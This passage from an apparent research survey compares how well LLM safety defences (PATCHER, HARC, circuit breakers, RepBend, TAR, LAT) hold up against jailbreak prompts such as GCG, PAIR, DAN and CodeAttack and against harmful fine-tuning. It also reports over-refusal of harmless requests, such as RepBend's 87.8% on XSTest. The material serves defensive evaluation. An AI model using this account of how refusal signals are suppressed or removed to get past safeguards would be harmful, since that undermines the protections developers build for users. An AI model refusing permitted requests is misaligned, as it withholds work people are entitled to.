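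Running a search such as GCG afresh against the defended model is a better test, but its result still depends on the search budget. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with attack compute, even after adversarial training. Their trend lines assume that the odds of success follow a power law,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $p$ is the success rate, $\kappa$ is the compute, and $c$ and $a$ depend on the model and the attack. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time and $a = 0.5$. An attacker who spends 100 times as much multiplies the odds by 10 and succeeds about 17% of the time. A test that stops at the smaller budget would have reported a robust model.

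As in the tests of TAR, an average can obscure how well the best attack works. After continuous adversarial training, the six attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 12.5% of the time on average, but the best one succeeded 21.2%. Someone who designs an attack for this model could do at least that well, since always using the best of the six requires no adaptation to the defence.

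## Does robustness carry over between prompt attacks and fine-tuning?

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can attack it with prompts, fine-tuning, or both, so a developer would like a single defence against both. Most of the defences described so far were tested against only one kind of attack, but a few experiments have compared the two.

### Why transfer might happen, and why it might not

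Prompt attacks and fine-tuning can both change the internal activations that lead a model to refuse. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) located two such signals in Llama-3.1-8B by taking the difference between its average activations on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. At the last token of the user's request, this difference gives a direction that tracks whether the model recognises harm, and at the formatting tokens after the request, it gives one that tracks whether the model will refuse.

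In some of the later layers, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, so a prompt can suppress one signal without the other. DAN prompts, which ask the model to adopt a persona, suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. PAIR's rewritten requests did the reverse. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppressed both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly, but only after the model had begun writing its harmful answer.

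Fine-tuning can break the same process by changing the weights. As a toy example, suppose a model refuses whenever $w \cdot h$ is positive, where $h$ is the vector of activations for a request and $w$ is the vector of weights that turns them into a decision. A prompt attack changes $h$ and a fine-tuning attack changes $w$. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the vectors, the smallest changes that bring the score down to zero have lengths

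$$d_{\text{prompt}} = \|h\|\cos\varphi, \qquad d_{\text{fine-tuning}} = \|w\|\cos\varphi$$

If the activations $h$ have length 5, the weights $w$ have length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.6, the prompt attacker has to move $h$ by 3 and the fine-tuner has to move $w$ by 1.2. Training that reduces the angle between $h$ and $w$ makes both attacks harder. Training that only lengthens $h$ makes the prompt attack harder but not the fine-tuning attack, and training that only lengthens $w$ does the reverse.

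In a real model, a fine-tuner has more freedom than a prompt attacker. A prompt can only produce activations that correspond to some string of tokens, while a fine-tuner can change every layer, including those that compute $h$. A model could therefore resist every prompt and still fail after a few training steps. Robustness to fine-tuning can also fail to transfer to prompt attacks. Booster, for example, slows harmful learning, which doesn't hinder an attacker who doesn't train the model.

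### From fine-tuning defences to prompt attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tests PATCHER, which trains a model to stay safe after simulated fine-tuning, against three prompt attacks. GCG searched for a 20-token suffix over 50 iterations. ICA, an in-context attack, put five examples of harmful answers in the prompt. PAIR rewrote each request in 30 parallel attempts of three rounds each.

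The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is the only method listed that the researchers chose as a defence against prompt attacks.

| Training | GCG (%) | ICA (%) | PAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT on refusals | 53.5 | 12.0 | 95.5 |
| Vaccine | 85.0 | 52.5 | 99.5 |
| Booster | 44.0 | 9.0 | 85.5 |
| TAR | 67.5 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| LAT | 47.0 | 6.5 | 55.0 |
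| PATCHER | 15.0 | 1.5 | 53.5 |

PATCHER lowered the success rate of all three attacks compared with plain SFT, even though its training included no prompt attacks. It did much better than LAT against GCG and about as well against PAIR. However, the LAT model may have been a weak baseline. The related method that Fu and Wang tested cut GCG's success on Qwen2.5-7B by more than two-thirds, whereas LAT barely improved on plain SFT in the PATCHER paper. That paper describes tuning the settings for Vaccine and Booster but gives no settings for LAT.

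Vaccine and TAR left the model easier to attack with prompts than plain SFT did, so training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning doesn't reliably protect it against prompt attacks. Vaccine's result is surprising because it trains the model to refuse when its activations shift, and prompt attacks also shift them. TAR's simulated attacks may not explain its result, because the model had only 250 updates, compared with 15,000 for plain SFT, and may not have learned to refuse as well.

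The researchers suggest that training against large weight changes also makes a model less sensitive to changes in its text embeddings. They cite earlier work in which training against weight changes made networks more robust to altered inputs, but they don't test this explanation on PATCHER.

They also don't report an over-refusal test. They measured usefulness by accuracy on maths, general knowledge and instruction-following after further fine-tuning, which could have removed any over-refusal. The prompt attacks targeted the model before that fine-tuning. PATCHER doesn't make the model refuse everything, since PAIR still succeeded more than half the time, but it may make it refuse more harmless requests than plain SFT. In the earlier one-score example, PATCHER worked by raising the refusal score on harmful requests. If it also raised the score on harmless requests that look suspicious,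 the model would refuse more of them.

The GCG search was also short, and longer searches usually succeed more often. The reduction from 53.5% to 15.0% is large enough to suggest some real transfer, but a test on harmless requests would show how much of the reduction comes from indiscriminate refusal.

### From prompt defences to fine-tuning

Chua and colleagues designed HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, to resist prompt attacks. They don't claim that it resists attackers who can change the weights, but they did test it under fine-tuning. They compared it with plain SFT on refusals and with two other methods that change a model's representations:

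- HARC trains a LoRA adapter so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions. It does this when the model reads the prompt and again over the first 32 tokens of the answer.
- Circuit breakers redirect the activations on harmful inputs away from those of the original model. In this experiment, the loss applied to layers 10 and 20.
- RepBend pushes harmful activations away from the original ones in every layer from 20 to the last, while penalising changes on harmless prompts.

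For a harmful prompt, HARC's loss at each chosen layer is

$$L = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. If the model recognises harm ($p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$) but isn't going to refuse ($p_{\text{ref}} = -0.1$), the loss is 0.6, all of it from the second term. On harmless prompts, a similar loss pushes both signals down. Two further terms teach refusals and keep the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

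The table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B. The harm score is a judge's average grade under four prompt attacks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the last column, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned each model on harmful completions and tested it every 20 steps.

| Training | Harm score under prompt attacks | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) | Under harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 0.430 | 10.9 | – |
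| Plain SFT on refusals | 0.157 | 23.9 | Failed about as quickly as HARC |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5 | Fell to the original model's level within about 160 examples |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3 | Resisted partly up to about 400 examples |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8 | Attack success stayed at zero |

The most informative comparison is between HARC and plain SFT, because they used the same training data and adapter settings. In this test, HARC's extra loss terms made the model more robust to prompt attacks and less prone to over-refusal, but gave it no clear advantage under fine-tuning.

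HARC targets only two directions in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. Chua and colleagues argue that this preserves the model's abilities but also makes HARC easy to undo, because an attacker needs to disturb only those directions. Circuit breakers change the activations more broadly at their two layers, so an attacker has more to undo. The RepNoise experiments are consistent with this explanation, since protection depended on changing layers throughout the network.

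But plain SFT failed about as quickly as HARC, even though its loss doesn't restrict it to changing two directions. Its effect may still be narrow in practice, since ordinary safety training mostly changes the opening tokens of a response. Researchers could test the explanation by varying how many directions a defence changes while keeping its resistance to prompt attacks the same.

Chua and colleagues attribute RepBend's score of zero to the model refusing nearly all inputs. That would explain a low score before the attack, but not why fine-tuning failed to restore compliance when it succeeded with the SFT model. RepBend may also have damaged the model's ability to write useful answers. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 0.516, down from 0.755 for the original model. Fine-tuning the RepBend model on harmless instructions would help distinguish these explanations, because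 a damaged model should recover slowly. Chua and colleagues also rewrote RepBend's training code, so the original code might produce different results.

### Comparing attacks across many models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether evaluators could estimate a model's vulnerability to unknown prompts by attacking its internals. Most of their experiments concern unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge rather than teach refusal. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove biology knowledge with dangerous uses. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one released TAR model, for 65 models in total.

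They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which change the model's activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions for some of the methods, using the checkpoint that best combined unlearning with general ability.

| Model | Before attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70 | 75 | 71 |
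| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Prompt attacks on the model trained with circuit breakers recovered only two points of accuracy, but tampering recovered 40. Someone who tested this model only with prompts would have thought the knowledge was almost gone. The model trained with TAR resisted both kinds of attack, but it scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model, so it was hardly usable.

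The better of two fine-tuning attacks (LoRA and full-parameter) did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can recover, but the exceptions show that it isn't a strict upper bound. A prompt attacker with more time or a better method could produce more exceptions.

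An attack that always recovers more knowledge than any prompt may still not show which models are most vulnerable to prompts. In these experiments, the attacks that best tracked prompt success across models were milder forms of tampering, such as altering activations, deleting a few weights or fine-tuning on harmless text. Fine-tuning on biology papers recovered more knowledge, but its results followed a different pattern across models. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst prompt result, including tampering attacks raised the correlation with the true result from 0.77 to 0.83. They did not consistently help predict the average prompt result.

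The evidence on refusals is thinner. Che and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight with safety training and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five ordinary prompt attacks on all eight safety-trained models, but the success of the two kinds of attack was not clearly correlated. Fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a private multi-turn attack, although tampering success did correlate with Cascade's. An evaluator who treated the fine-tuning result as an upper limit could therefore underestimate a strong prompt attack.

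### Telling correlation from transfer

Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show that training against one kind of attack helps against the other. In this made-up example, two models receive training against prompt attacks:

| Model | Prompt attack success (%) | Fine-tuning attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, before | 80 | 90 |
| B, before | 40 | 60 |
| A, after | 30 | 90 |
| B, after | 10 | 60 |

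The model that is more vulnerable to prompt attacks is also more vulnerable to fine-tuning, both before and after the training. But the training did not change how well the fine-tuning attack worked, so the robustness did not transfer.

In the unlearning experiments, a correlation could arise just because some checkpoints had more knowledge to recover. Che and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy after each attack, and a checkpoint that had lost little knowledge could regain only a little under any attack. They reduced this problem by giving less weight to models with poor unlearning scores. Checkpoints from the same training run also resemble one another, so the 65 models aren't independent samples.

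Testing for transfer requires models that differ only in their training against attacks. RMU with and without LAT nearly meets this requirement, since Che and colleagues used the same main settings for both. RMU unlearns by disturbing the activations on dangerous text, and LAT adds resistance to further disturbances. The best prompt attack gained eight points without LAT and seven with it, while the best tampering attack gained 31 without LAT and 32 with it. Because LAT added almost no robustness to prompt attacks, this comparison can't show whether such robustness would transfer.

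A more decisive experiment would start with four copies of one model and give them all the same refusal data and number of updates. One copy would get no further defence, and the others would be trained against prompt attacks, simulated fine-tuning, or both. Researchers would then attack every copy with new prompts and fine-tune it on new harmful data, at several attack budgets, and repeat the experiment with different random seeds. If the prompt-trained copy withstood fine-tuning better than the undefended copy, the difference would measure transfer, and the copy trained against fine-tuning would show how much improvement was possible. The copy trained against both would show whether the two defences interfere with each other.

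They would also need to measure over-refusal and general ability before and after each attack. The PATCHER researchers already had three of the four models, trained with plain SFT, LAT and PATCHER. Fine-tuning the LAT model on harmful data and testing all three on harmless requests would fill much of the gap.
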